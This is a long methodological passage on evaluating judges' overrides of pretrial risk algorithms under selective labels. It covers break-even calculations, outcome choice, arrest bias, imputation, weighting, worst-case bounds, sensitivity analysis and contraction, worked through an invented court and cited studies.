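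When ΔM is not zero, the judge must have ranked some defendants differently than the algorithm did. She may have used private information, or given more or less weight than the algorithm to one of its inputs, such as whether the defendant is on parole. The mid-Atlantic tool is deliberately simple, so a judge who reweighted its inputs could in principle improve on it.

### The break-even figure

In the invented court, the judges and the algorithm each release 800 of the 1,000 defendants, so the algorithm's own cutoff is already the right one for the comparison. Both release the same 700 people, 84 of whom commit misconduct. The judges also release the 100 lenient overrides, with 25 misconduct cases, while the algorithm would instead release the 100 people whom the judges harshly overrode. Write h for the number of those 100 who would have committed misconduct. Then

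ΔM = (84 + 25)/800 − (84 + h)/800 = (25 − h)/800.

The overrides swap one group of 100 people for another, and they help only if h is greater than 25. If h is 20, for example, the misconduct rate is 0.6 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. The 700 people whom both would release and the 100 whom both would detain don't affect whether the overrides help.

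The break-even figure of 25 comes from this court's lenient overrides, so it isn't a general standard for harsh ones. If only 10 of the leniently released defendants had committed misconduct, the figure would have been 10. Detaining 100 people of whom 20 would have offended would then be a good swap, but it is a bad one when the figure is 25. An analyst therefore can't judge the accuracy of harsh overrides without knowing whom the judges released in place of the people they detained.

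### When release rates differ

Now suppose the judges make the same 100 harsh overrides but only 50 lenient ones, 10 of which end in misconduct. They release 750 people and see 94 misconduct cases. The algorithm would have released 800 people, and if h is 20, there would have been 104 misconduct cases. In that case, the judges have prevented 10 cases by jailing 50 more people.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm detention does. Let c be the harm of detaining one person, measured in misconduct cases. The total harm is 94 + 250c under the judges' decisions and 104 + 200c under the algorithm's. The judges' decisions do less harm only if detaining someone does less than a fifth of the harm of a misconduct case (c < 0.2).

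The same-rate comparison removes c because both sides detain 250 people. To reach 250, the algorithm must also detain the 50 highest-scoring people among the 800 it would release. If 12 of those 50 would have offended, the remaining 750 produce 92 misconduct cases, against the judges' 94. In that case, the judges were slightly less accurate than the algorithm, even though their decisions led to fewer cases than its actual recommendations would have.

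Angelova and colleagues' estimates of social costs show how much a comparison can depend on c. They value 300 fewer misconduct offences a year at about $2.8 million, or roughly $9,300 each, and releasing 1,950 more people a year at about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, or roughly $30,000 each. With these figures c is about 3, so detaining a defendant would cost more than an average offence even if the defendant were certain to commit one. This doesn't justify releasing everyone, because they used the lowest available cost for each type of offence, such as the cost of an assault for all crimes against persons, including murder. But anyone who ranks a judge against an algorithm with a different release rate has assumed some value of c.

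Holding the release rate fixed also has drawbacks. The comparison treats every detention as equally harmful, so a judge gets no credit for releasing a single parent and instead detaining someone with less to lose. It can't identify the best release rate either. Angelova and colleagues note that judges could instead choose a new release rate after seeing the algorithm's ranking, which would answer a different question.

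### Which outcome to count

Misconduct in the mid-Atlantic study means missing court or being arrested again. At the time of Kleinberg and colleagues' study, New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court. In their data, 15.2% of released defendants missed court, 25.8% were arrested again, and 3.7% were arrested for a violent crime. A judge may be good at predicting one of these outcomes but not another.

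The choice can reverse the conclusion about the invented court. Let h be 20, so that the judges' lenient overrides lead to 25 cases of misconduct, their harsh ones prevent 20, and the overrides look harmful overall. Suppose that 3 of the 25 cases are violent arrests, while 8 of the 20 prevented cases would have been. If a violent arrest counts w times as much as any other misconduct, the lenient overrides add 22 + 3w of weighted misconduct and the harsh ones prevent 12 + 8w. The overrides are then an improvement whenever w is greater than 2.

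Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis with missed court appearances alone, any new arrest alone, violent arrests alone, and a measure weighted by social cost, and found similar results. They estimate that 91% of judges do worse than the algorithm on the cost-weighted measure, compared with 90% on the original one. This is good evidence that the judges who did badly were not simply concentrating on more serious crimes, although the cost-weighted measure is a weaker test than it may seem because it assigns a low cost to the worst violence.

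The outcome an algorithm is trained to predict also matters. Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm trained to predict missed court would also reduce violent crime, but that one trained to predict violent crime could cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without detaining more people. If an analyst scores judges on violent arrests but compares them with an algorithm trained to predict missed court, the comparison unfairly favors the judges.

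### Arrest as a proxy for crime

The court wants to prevent crimes, but its files record arrests. According to *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), the chance that a violent crime leads to an arrest varies with the characteristics of the offence, including the offender's race. Two people who are equally likely to offend can therefore have different chances of rearrest.

Two defendants can have the same 20% chance of committing a crime while on release but different chances of rearrest. If police make an arrest for half of the crimes in one defendant's neighbourhood and for a quarter in the other's, the chances of rearrest are 10% and 5%. An algorithm that uses addresses to predict arrests will rank the first defendant as riskier. A judge who ignores addresses will sometimes override it, and her overrides will look inaccurate if the outcome is arrest, but ignoring the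 address would not make her less accurate if the outcome were crime.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, found the same pattern in a stylised model of crime and policing. When neighbourhood has little effect on offending, a risk model that includes it predicts arrests better than a simpler model but predicts crime worse. Releasing every defendant would not solve this problem, because the analyst would have complete arrest data but still no record of crimes.

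Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* that most studies testing risk scores for racial bias have in effect treated arrests as an unbiased measure of offending. A law article, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), attributes the distortion to people's decision to use rearrest as a measure of reoffending. An analyst who grades judges by rearrest makes the same decision, and can unfairly favor an algorithm trained on arrests.

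Surveys can partly correct for crimes that never lead to an arrest. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate what share of each type of crime leads to an arrest in each group, by age, gender and race, and then divides arrests by that share. For example, 50 arrests at an arrest rate of 25% imply 200 offences. This can correct a group's average but can't identify which released defendants committed these crimes. It helps an analyst check whether a conclusion about many overrides holds under a different measure of crime, but is of little use for grading one judge.

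Missed court dates don't depend on police patrols, so they are worth reporting separately. But court records also contain errors. Angelova and colleagues found misconduct entries for 1.4% of detained defendants, which they attributed to miscoding.

### Aims the score leaves out

A comparison of misconduct rates assumes that the judge was trying to minimise misconduct. The law in the mid-Atlantic city requires judges to do so. Bail judges there may consider a defendant's characteristics only as far as they bear on the risk of misconduct, and their instructions rule out other grounds, such as a defendant's refusal to admit guilt.

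When sentencing a convicted person, a judge may consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better than the judge, she may not have sentenced badly. They call the error of scoring a decision on only one of its aims *omitted payoff bias*.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that sentencing judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges were consistently lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Youth raises the predicted risk, but *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* explains that courts can also treat it as a reason for a milder sentence, because they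 consider young people less culpable.

One reason to call such a judge inaccurate is that the institution adopted the algorithm to reduce reoffending, and the public is harmed when a judge releases riskier people, whatever her motives. Another is that if any unstated aim could excuse a bad result, no result could count against a judge. The argument against is that she may have predicted the risk well. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence, knowing that he is likely to reoffend, has made a choice about punishment that the law leaves to her, and better predictions would not change her mind.

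The second argument is stronger wherever the law permits the other aim. The analyst should then say that the overrides raised reoffending, without calling them prediction errors. The first argument has more force at bail, because the law sets a single aim. Even there, Angelova and colleagues caution that poor prediction may not be the only reason a judge with a positive ΔM falls short of her legal mandate.

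An analyst can test whether people gave up accuracy for another aim by measuring that aim directly. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so a trade-off between the two is unlikely to explain the other judges' lower accuracy. For aims that can't be measured, analysts can use econometric tests of whether any consistent set of preferences could explain a judge's decisions.

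### Accurate compared with what

ΔM compares the judge with the algorithm alone, but an analyst could choose other benchmarks. The table below applies several to the invented court, assuming that, if released, 20 of the 100 harshly overridden defendants and 40 of the 100 whom both the judges and the algorithm would detain would have committed misconduct. In every row, 800 people are released.

| Who decides | Expected misconduct cases | Rate among those released |
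|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 104 | 13.0% |
| Judges with the algorithm | 109 | 13.6% |
| Algorithm, with 100 harsh and 100 lenient overrides chosen at random | 123.5 | 15.4% |
| Random release of 800 people | 135 | 16.9% |
| Judges without the algorithm | Unknown | Unknown |

These judges choose their overrides much better than chance would, but the court would do slightly better without any overrides. The judges would look skilled if a report gave only the comparison with chance, and useless if it gave only the comparison with the algorithm.

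A judge does better than random release whenever the people she detains are riskier on average than the people she releases. This is an easy standard to meet, yet Angelova and colleagues estimate that 69% of the mid-Atlantic judges don't meet it (standard error 14 percentage points). They describe these judges' overrides as no better than random, but their benchmark randomises every release decision, as in the fourth row of the table, not just the overrides.

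The choice of algorithm also matters. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model trained on the same inputs, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. The points system is the right comparison for deciding whether judges should follow the tool they have, while the stronger model is more relevant to a city considering buying a new one.

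Kleinberg and colleagues also compared judges with an algorithm trained to predict whether a judge would release a defendant. They ranked defendants by that predicted probability, and releasing them in that order did much better than the judges' actual decisions. The algorithm had less information than the judges, so the judges' departures from their usual pattern in particular cases seem to have been mostly noise.

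The unaided human is the right benchmark for deciding whether to introduce an algorithm, because a judge can do worse than the algorithm and still do better than she would have without it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but much less accurately than the algorithm.

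Unaided judges can be hard to find. The New York judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' data already received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone and a local address. The results therefore reflect the judges' own judgment combined with whatever influence the checklist had.

Comparisons with the unaided benchmark can also give different results at different times. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) explains that an algorithm may improve decisions at first and help less later, because people start to accept every recommendation or get annoyed and ignore them all. People may also make worse decisions at first and then learn when to trust the tool. A comparison made in the first month could therefore favour introducing the algorithm, while the same comparison a year later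 could count against it.

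## Working from recorded outcomes: imputation, reweighting and worst-case ranges

An analyst who has only the invented court's files can start with the *naive comparison* between the judges' 13.6% and the 12% recorded for the algorithm's release group, which puts the algorithm ahead by 1.6 points. This comparison assumes that 12 of the 100 harshly overridden defendants would have offended, the same rate as among the 700 in that group whom the judges released.

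Angelova and colleagues split the naive gap into two parts:

naive gap = ΔM + (E[Y* | A = 1] − E[Y* | A = 1, D = 1])

E[Y* | …] means the average misconduct potential of the group described after the bar. The bracket is therefore the selection bias, which is the rate for all 800 people the algorithm would release minus the rate for the 700 whom the judges also released. If h, the number of harshly overridden defendants who would have offended, is 20, then ΔM is 0.6 points, and the other 1 point of the algorithm's apparent lead is selection bias from the missing outcomes.

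The mid-Atlantic court's records suggest that the two groups differ. Among defendants recommended for release, those whom judges detained had more prior arrests and convictions than those whom judges released, and were more often on parole or probation, homeless, or without a telephone number. An analyst can at least correct for differences like these, because the files record them.

### Filling in outcomes from similar cases

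Suppose the invented court's files show whether each defendant has missed a court date before. The 800 people with a release recommendation divide as follows.

| Earlier missed court date | Released | Misconduct among the released | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 560 | 56 (10%) | 40 |
| Yes | 140 | 28 (20%) | 60 |

*Imputation* means filling in a missing outcome with an estimate. The analyst gives each detained defendant the misconduct rate of released defendants with the same history, which produces 4 expected cases among the 40 and 12 among the 60. The total is 16 cases instead of 12, which raises the algorithm's rate from 12% to 12.5% and reduces its lead over the judges from 1.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

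With dozens of recorded characteristics, few defendants match exactly, so analysts fit a model that predicts the outcome from all the characteristics. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the completed outcome as D × Y + (1 − D) × Ŷ, which is the recorded outcome for accepted cases and a predicted one, Ŷ, for the rest. Ŷ is a random draw, so someone with a predicted risk of 20% gets a 1 about one time in five. Rounding each prediction to the nearest whole number instead would give a 0 to everyone with a risk below 50%, and all 100 detained defendants would look harmless.

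Lenders call this kind of imputation *reject inference*, because the missing outcomes belong mostly to applicants they rejected. Their versions are often crude. According to Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, researchers take the default rate of accepted applicants and apply a coarse adjustment to get a rate for the rejected ones. Whether the adjustment is right is something the accepted loans cannot show. One of the articles they cite, by Hand and Henley in 1993, has the title *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?*

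The adjustment matters a lot when most outcomes are missing. Rambachan and colleagues use 372,346 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. The bank funded about a third of them, and 2% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The default rate across all applicants is 2% if unfunded applicants would have defaulted at the same rate, and about 3.3% if they would have defaulted twice as often.

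Some of the unfunded applicants turned down an offer from the bank, perhaps because another lender offered better terms. They may well be safer than the applicants the bank refused, so a single adjustment for both groups is likely to be wrong for each. An analyst measuring harsh overrides needs only the refusals and should separate them before making any adjustment.

### Reweighting the released cases

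*Inverse-probability weighting* gets at the same quantity without predicting anyone's conduct. It counts each released defendant more than once, to stand in for similar people whom the judges detained. Let π(x) be the share of defendants with recorded characteristics x whom the judges released. The estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate is

(1/800) × Σ D × Y / π(x),

where the sum runs over all 800 people with a release recommendation. Detained defendants contribute nothing, since D is 0 for them.

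Judges released 560 of the 600 people with no earlier missed court date, so the release probability π is 0.93 and each released person counts as 1.07 people. They released 140 of the 200 people who had missed a court date, so π is 0.7 and each released person counts as 1.43. The 56 misconduct cases in the lower-risk group become 60 and the 28 in the higher-risk group become 40. The estimated misconduct rate is therefore 100 out of 800, which is again 12.5%.

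The two methods agree exactly here because the example has only two kinds of defendant. In real data, imputation depends on a good model of misconduct and weighting depends on a good model of the judges' decisions, and the answers can differ. A *doubly robust* estimator combines them and needs only one of the models to be right. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses such an estimator to evaluate predictions for a population in which no outcomes are recorded.

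To illustrate the combination, suppose the analyst's model ignores missed court dates and predicts a 12% chance of misconduct for everyone, or 96 cases among the 800. For the 560 released people with no earlier missed date, it predicts 67.2 cases when there were 56. The excess of 11.2 becomes 12 after weighting, and the analyst subtracts it. For the 140 released people with an earlier missed date, the model predicts 16.8 cases when there were 28. The shortfall of 11.2 becomes 16 after weighting, and the analyst adds it. The corrected total is 96 − 12 + 16 = 100, the same as before, because good weights corrected for the model's errors.

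### Private information and cases that nobody releases

Imputation and weighting both assume that outcomes are missing at random, or formally that P(Y* = 1 | x, D = 0) = P(Y* = 1 | x, D = 1). Statisticians also call this *selection on observables* or *no unobserved confounding*. Doubly robust estimators rely on the same assumption.

Imputing outcomes from recorded characteristics comes close to assuming the answer about overrides, because it treats judges as having no useful private information. Suppose a judge detains a man because his sister has told the court that he plans to leave the state. Imputation assigns him the risk of similar men who had no such plan. The judge can still get credit for using the recorded characteristics better than the algorithm does, but none for what she learned from the sister. Imputation can also make bad judges look better. If a judge detains people because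 of how they dress, and those people are safer than others with the same record, it overstates their risk and understates the harm she does.

Analysts can account for information that the algorithm doesn't use, as long as they have it themselves. Angelova and colleagues collected and coded the written reports that the mid-Atlantic judges work from, so they could account for some facts that the score ignores, such as an officer's note that the defendant was a threat to others. Even with these unusually full records, they call selection on observables a strong assumption and use a different method for their main results.

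The other assumption, known as *positivity* or *overlap*, is that judges release some defendants of every kind, so π(x) is never zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the assumption is rarely reasonable when people's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

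When overlap fails, neither method gives an obvious warning. A prediction model will still produce a risk for murder defendants by extrapolating from people charged with other things. Weighting leaves them out, because no murder defendant was released. A simple check is to add up the weights. In the example they come to 800, as they should. If the judges had detained all 20 defendants of some kind, the weights would add up to only 780.

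Estimates also become unreliable when overlap nearly fails, so Liu and colleagues assume strict overlap, in which the chance of an outcome being recorded stays above some minimum. If judges release one in 50 defendants of a certain kind, a single released person may stand in for 50. Whether that person turns up to court then changes the estimate for the 800 by more than 6 percentage points.

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy at once. Recording more about each defendant leaves less room for private information, but it also divides defendants into narrower groups, which makes it more likely that nobody in a given group was released. The Allegheny County data used by De-Arteaga and her co-authors have over 800 variables for each report.

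### Verification bias

Medical researchers met the same problem earlier and call it *verification bias*. It arises when doctors evaluate a cheap test using only the patients who went on to have a definitive one. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, cite 1983 work on it by Begg and Greenes.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a blood test, and 100 test positive. Doctors biopsy all 100, along with 90 of the 900 who tested negative. They find disease in 50 of the 100 and in one of the 90. On these records, the blood test caught 50 of 51 cases, or 98%. But each biopsied patient with a negative test represents ten patients who tested negative, so a better estimate is 50 of 60, or 83%. This estimate again uses inverse-probability weighting, which works only if the doctors chose the 90 without regard to other signs of disease. If they picked the patients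 who looked ill, weighting by ten overstates the number of missed cases.

Schubert and colleagues found a more serious failure in models that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They trained three models to predict whether a patient would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed, which doctors could establish only for patients they sent for catheterisation. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients but between 0.381 and 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing.

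The proposed explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal-looking tracing for catheterisation only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Tested patients with normal tracings are therefore unusually ill, and a model trained only on the tracings learns to associate normal ones with higher risk. In a simulation, this reversal appeared even when the model's risk estimates for tested patients were exactly right.

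Untested patients have no catheterisation result, so the researchers used serious cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute. This change of outcome could explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it, because models trained only on types of heart attack that show up on the tracing still scored between 0.680 and 0.709.

Bail decisions could produce a similar error. If judges release people with long records only when something reassures them, the released defendants with long records will be unusually safe. An analyst who assumes that detained defendants with long records have the same misconduct rate will set h too low and make the judges' harsh overrides look worse than they were. High accuracy among released defendants does not rule out this error, since the models in the heart study were accurate for the patients whose outcomes were recorded.

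Weighting and imputation correct for missing outcomes only if the records explain why the outcomes are missing. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes this point about patients after cardiac arrest. Once doctors withdraw life support, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered, so the paper uses experts' judgments of what would have happened.

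### Treating consistent decisions as outcomes

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed using experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes for kinds of cases where experts nearly always make the same decision. They argue that the experts are probably right about such cases.

They tried this on 83,311 reports, concerning 47,305 children, made to the Allegheny County child-protection hotline from 2010 to 2014. For the reports that workers screened in, the data include whether the county placed the child outside the home within 730 days. The researchers used the first report about each child and trained a model to predict the worker's decision, which is recorded for every report. Where the predicted chance of screening in was below 5%, they recorded the outcome as "no placement". They then trained a second model to predict placement on the filled-in and observed outcomes. In one version,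 they also applied inverse-probability weights.

On the real data, the additions made no difference to overall accuracy. The researchers think this is probably because the first model predicted a screen-out with high confidence for only a few reports, so the method had little to add. The method did help in a second test, in which they changed every report with a predicted chance of screening in of 90% or less to a screen-out with no placement. A model trained only on the recorded outcomes then did badly on the screened-out reports, which the researchers could detect only by including the filled-in cases in the evaluation. However, this change made the workers' consistent decisions correct by construction, so the test shows how much the method helps if consistent decisions are correct, but not whether they are.

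The method is circular when used to measure overrides, because it assumes that staff were right whenever nearly all of them disagreed with the algorithm. Suppose the tool recommends investigating a kind of report that workers almost always screen out. The method records "no placement" for all of these reports, so every lenient override counts as correct. In bail, the equivalent step would record misconduct for every defendant of a kind that judges always detain, so every harsh override of such a defendant would count as correct.

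Staff can agree because they share a mistake. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct particularly well. If most judges in a court did this, they would consistently detain people from out of state, and the method would count that habit as expertise.

The later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledges that experts may be consistent because they share errors or biases, and that observed data alone can't show whether they do. It also checks whether the consistency is real, because usually only one worker handles each report, and what looks like agreement may be the habit of a single person who, for example, takes all the weekend calls. The researchers estimate how much each worker's past decisions contribute to the model's prediction, and infer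 agreement only if the prediction doesn't depend on one or a few people. They also suggest comparing demographic groups for signs of shared bias, though they say this isn't conclusive.

A safer use of consistent decisions is to find cases that need closer examination. De-Arteaga and her co-authors point out that when a placement model contradicts decisions that workers make with confidence, either the model or the workers must be wrong. An analyst can list these cases without first deciding who is right.

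### Adding facts from outside the data

In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) allow for private information and use outside knowledge to limit its effect. In their model, which they apply to the example of breast-cancer testing, a woman's risk depends on recorded features and on an unrecorded quantity, such as symptoms that only the doctor sees. Her chance of being tested depends on her risk and on other influences, such as unequal access to health care.

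This method extends Heckman's approach from the 1970s, which models the decision and the outcome together and estimates how far unrecorded factors influence both. Without further information, the estimates from Heckman's model depend largely on assumptions about the distribution of the unrecorded factors, so Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints.

The *prevalence constraint* fixes how common the disease is in the whole population. They studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About 51% had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those tested received a diagnosis. Published statistics put the rate for all such women at about 2%. The average risk of the untested women follows by subtraction:

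(2% − 0.51 × 3%) / 0.49 ≈ 1%.

The *expertise constraint* assumes that certain features affect who gets a test only through the patient's risk. Height, for example, shouldn't matter to a doctor who already knows that risk. The constraint was not applied to race, income, genetic features or age, which may affect testing for other reasons.

On 200 simulated datasets, both constraints made the estimates more precise and generally brought them closer to the truth. The researchers generated these datasets from the same model they then fitted, so the constraints were true by design. On the real data, the model's risk estimates predicted cancer diagnoses, and its estimates of who got tested matched known public health policy. These results are encouraging, but the estimates for untested women still depend on the distribution assumed for the unrecorded part of risk, which the researchers chose partly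 because it made the model faster to fit.

Knowing the prevalence would completely solve the invented court's problem. If p is the misconduct rate that all 800 people with a release recommendation would have had if released, the rate among the 100 detained is (p − 10.5%) / 0.125. If p is 13%, this rate is 20%, and the judges' overrides are slightly harmful. If p is 14%, the rate is 28%, and the overrides help. The detained are only an eighth of the group, so an error of one percentage point in p becomes an error of eight points in their rate. The analyst would need to know p very precisely, and courts have no equivalent of national cancer statistics to provide it.

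The expertise constraint is harder to defend for judges than for doctors. It requires the analyst to name a characteristic that judges treat purely as a sign of risk and weigh correctly, but a study of overrides is usually meant to test whether judges do that.

### Worst-case ranges

An analyst who doesn't want to make any of these assumptions can still report a range, using the *worst-case bounds* associated with the econometrician Charles Manski. Of the 100 harshly overridden defendants, anywhere from none to all would have offended, so the algorithm's misconduct rate is between 84/800 = 10.5% and 184/800 = 23%. The judges' 13.6% falls inside this range, so we can't tell from the records whether the judges or the algorithm did better.

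The width of the range, 12.5 points, equals the share of the algorithm's release group that the judges detained. The range narrows only if judges make harsh overrides less often, not if the court hears more cases, so the method is least informative in courts where judges use their discretion most.

Angelova and colleagues calculated a worst-case range for the mid-Atlantic court. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was 0% if they assumed that every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, and 98% if they assumed that none would have. Their main estimate of 90% is inside this range, but the range includes almost every possible value. An analyst can narrow it by using information from the most lenient judges.

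The choice of measure can make a range wider than it needs to be. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, consider comparisons in which the same missing outcomes affect both sides. Suppose we measure accuracy as the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right, counting a detention as right if the person would have offended. Accuracy then also depends on the 100 defendants whom both the judges and the algorithm would detain, of whom k would have offended. The judges made 691 + h + k correct decisions, an accuracy between 69.1% and 89.1%. The algorithm would have made 741 − h + k, an accuracy between 64.1% and 84.1%.

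An analyst who subtracts one range from the other will conclude that the algorithm's accuracy could be anything from 25 points lower to 15 points higher. But k is the same number in both expressions, so it cancels:

(741 − h + k) − (691 + h + k) = 50 − 2h.

The true range is from 15 points lower to 5 points higher, half as wide. The two are equal when h is 25, the same break-even figure as before. Guerdan and colleagues prove that calculating the difference directly gives a narrower range for several common measures. It does not narrow the range for rates among the released, because those rates never include the people whom both sides would detain.

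Some conclusions can hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Judges released 560 of the 600 people with no earlier missed date, and 56 of those released committed misconduct. If all 40 detained defendants would have done so too, the rate for the whole group would be 96/600, or 16%. A rule that detains everyone in this group would therefore be wrong at least 84% of the time, while a rule that releases everyone would be wrong at most 16% of the time.

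Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning into a general method for comparing algorithms on accuracy and fairness. Without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing, they test whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available under some possible set of missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both of two demographic groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result holds when accuracy is defined as the share of correct classifications and fairness as both groups receiving each decision at similar rates. Their 2026 draft describes the theory, and software and applications to real data are still in preparation.

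This approach is better suited to judging algorithms than overrides. At worst, 16% of the 600 people would have offended if released, because most of them were released and did not offend. That is low enough to reject a rule that detains the whole group. But the 40 people whom judges detained might all have offended if released, so we can't say that any of those overrides was a mistake.

### How wrong the assumption would have to be

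In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst works out how strong the private information would have to be to change the conclusion. This approach falls between assuming that there is no private information and assuming nothing at all. Let Γ (gamma) be the ratio of the detained defendants' risk of offending to that of released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. A Γ of 1 means that the judges' choices reflect no useful private information, and a Γ of 2 means that the judges detained people who were twice as risky as their files suggest.

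The table shows the algorithm's misconduct rate in the invented court for several values of Γ. The middle column starts from the naive figure of 12 offenders among the 100 detained, and the right-hand column starts from the 16 that imputation gave after accounting for earlier missed court dates. The judges' rate is 13.6% throughout.

| Γ | Algorithm's rate, from the naive figure | Algorithm's rate, allowing for missed court dates |
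|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 16.5% |

Starting from the naive figure, h passes its break-even value of 25 and the verdict reverses when Γ reaches 25/12, or about 2.1. After the adjustment for missed court dates, the verdict reverses at 25/16, or about 1.6. The second threshold is lower because the adjustment already explains part of the difference between detained and released defendants, so private information has to explain less of it to reverse the verdict.

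The recorded data can help us judge whether a Γ of 1.6 is plausible. Taking missed court dates into account raised the expected number of offenders from 12 to 16, a factor of 1.33. The judges' private information would reverse the conclusion only if it separated risky from safe defendants better than missed court dates do. This seems unlikely in a court where judges see little beyond the file, but it might not be where they question defendants and hear from their families.

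Kleinberg and colleagues did a version of this analysis for New York, varying how much more often detained defendants would have missed court than released ones. Rambachan and colleagues formalized it with upper and lower limits on Γ, applied separately to each kind of case. Setting both limits to 1 gives the estimate that assumes no private information, and loosening them far enough gives the worst-case range. Other sensitivity analyses limit how strongly private information affected the decision. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit the outcomes because it is hard to reason about what influenced the past choices of many different people.

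In the Australian bank's data, the average squared error of a credit score was 0.143, assuming no private information. If unfunded applicants could be up to twice as likely to default as similar funded ones, the error was between 0.138 and 0.182. The score was less accurate for applicants with below-average incomes, with an error of 0.169 against 0.136 for other applicants. This difference could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. Reporting this threshold, called a *breakdown value*, lets readers who disagree about private information see when their disagreement would change the conclusion.

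A value of Γ from one setting can't simply be reused in another, because its effect depends on the base rate. Doubling the risk adds 2 percentage points to a default rate of 2% but 12 to a misconduct rate of 12%.

The assumption about private information can also change which decisions count as overrides. Rambachan and colleagues built a second credit score that allowed for the possibility that unfunded applicants were up to twice as risky as similar funded ones. If a bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to the second one would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications. A loan officer who refused one of those applicants might be overriding the first score but following the second.

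In the bank analysis, the researchers set the lower limit on Γ at 1, which allowed unfunded applicants to be riskier than similar funded ones but never safer. That is reasonable for a lender whose staff mostly turn away bad risks. In a study of overrides, the same limit would rule out in advance that judges detain the safer defendants, so the analyst should include values below 1.

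## Using the most lenient decision-makers: contraction and bounds

Worst-case ranges assume nothing about what detained defendants would have done if released. An analyst can learn more by using differences in how many people judges detain. If a rota sends similar defendants to a judge who releases 90% and to another who releases 70%, many of the people the strict judge jails resemble people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes the court recorded.

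*The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced an evaluation method called *contraction* that is based on this difference. The analyst takes the group that the most lenient decision-maker released and shrinks it to the size of the group a stricter decision-maker would release.

### The procedure

The analyst needs records that identify who decided each case, a risk score for each case from an algorithm trained on other cases, and a target release rate r.

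1. Calculate every decision-maker's release rate and pick the most lenient person. Call the number of cases this person decided N and the number released R.
2. Leave the N − R people whom the lenient decision-maker detained in detention.
3. Rank the R released people by the algorithm's predicted risk.
4. Remove the riskiest people until r × N remain, and treat those removed as if the algorithm had detained them.
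5. Count the failures among the people who remain. All of them went home, so all of them have a recorded outcome.
6. Compare the count with the failures of a stricter decision-maker who released the same share r of comparable cases.

Contraction counts only what released people did, so the analyst never has to guess an outcome. Imputation and weighting, by contrast, become unreliable when judges use information the analyst doesn't have.

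Suppose a lenient judge hears 200 cases and releases 180 people, 27 of whom fail, meaning they miss court or are arrested again. A strict judge hears 200 comparable cases and releases 140 people, 18 of whom fail. To match the strict judge's 70% release rate, the analyst removes the 40 riskiest people from the lenient judge's 180. If 13 of the 27 failures are among those 40, 14 remain. The table adds a comparison in which the analyst removes 40 people at random.

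| | Released, of 200 | Failures | Failures as a share of cases judged | Failures as a share of those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 180 | 27 | 13.5% | 15.0% |
| Lenient judge, then 40 removed by the algorithm | 140 | 14 | 7.0% | 10.0% |
| Lenient judge, then 40 removed at random | 140 | 21 | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| Strict judge | 140 | 18 | 9.0% | 12.9% |

The strict judge did better than chance, with 18 failures against 21, but the algorithm did better still.

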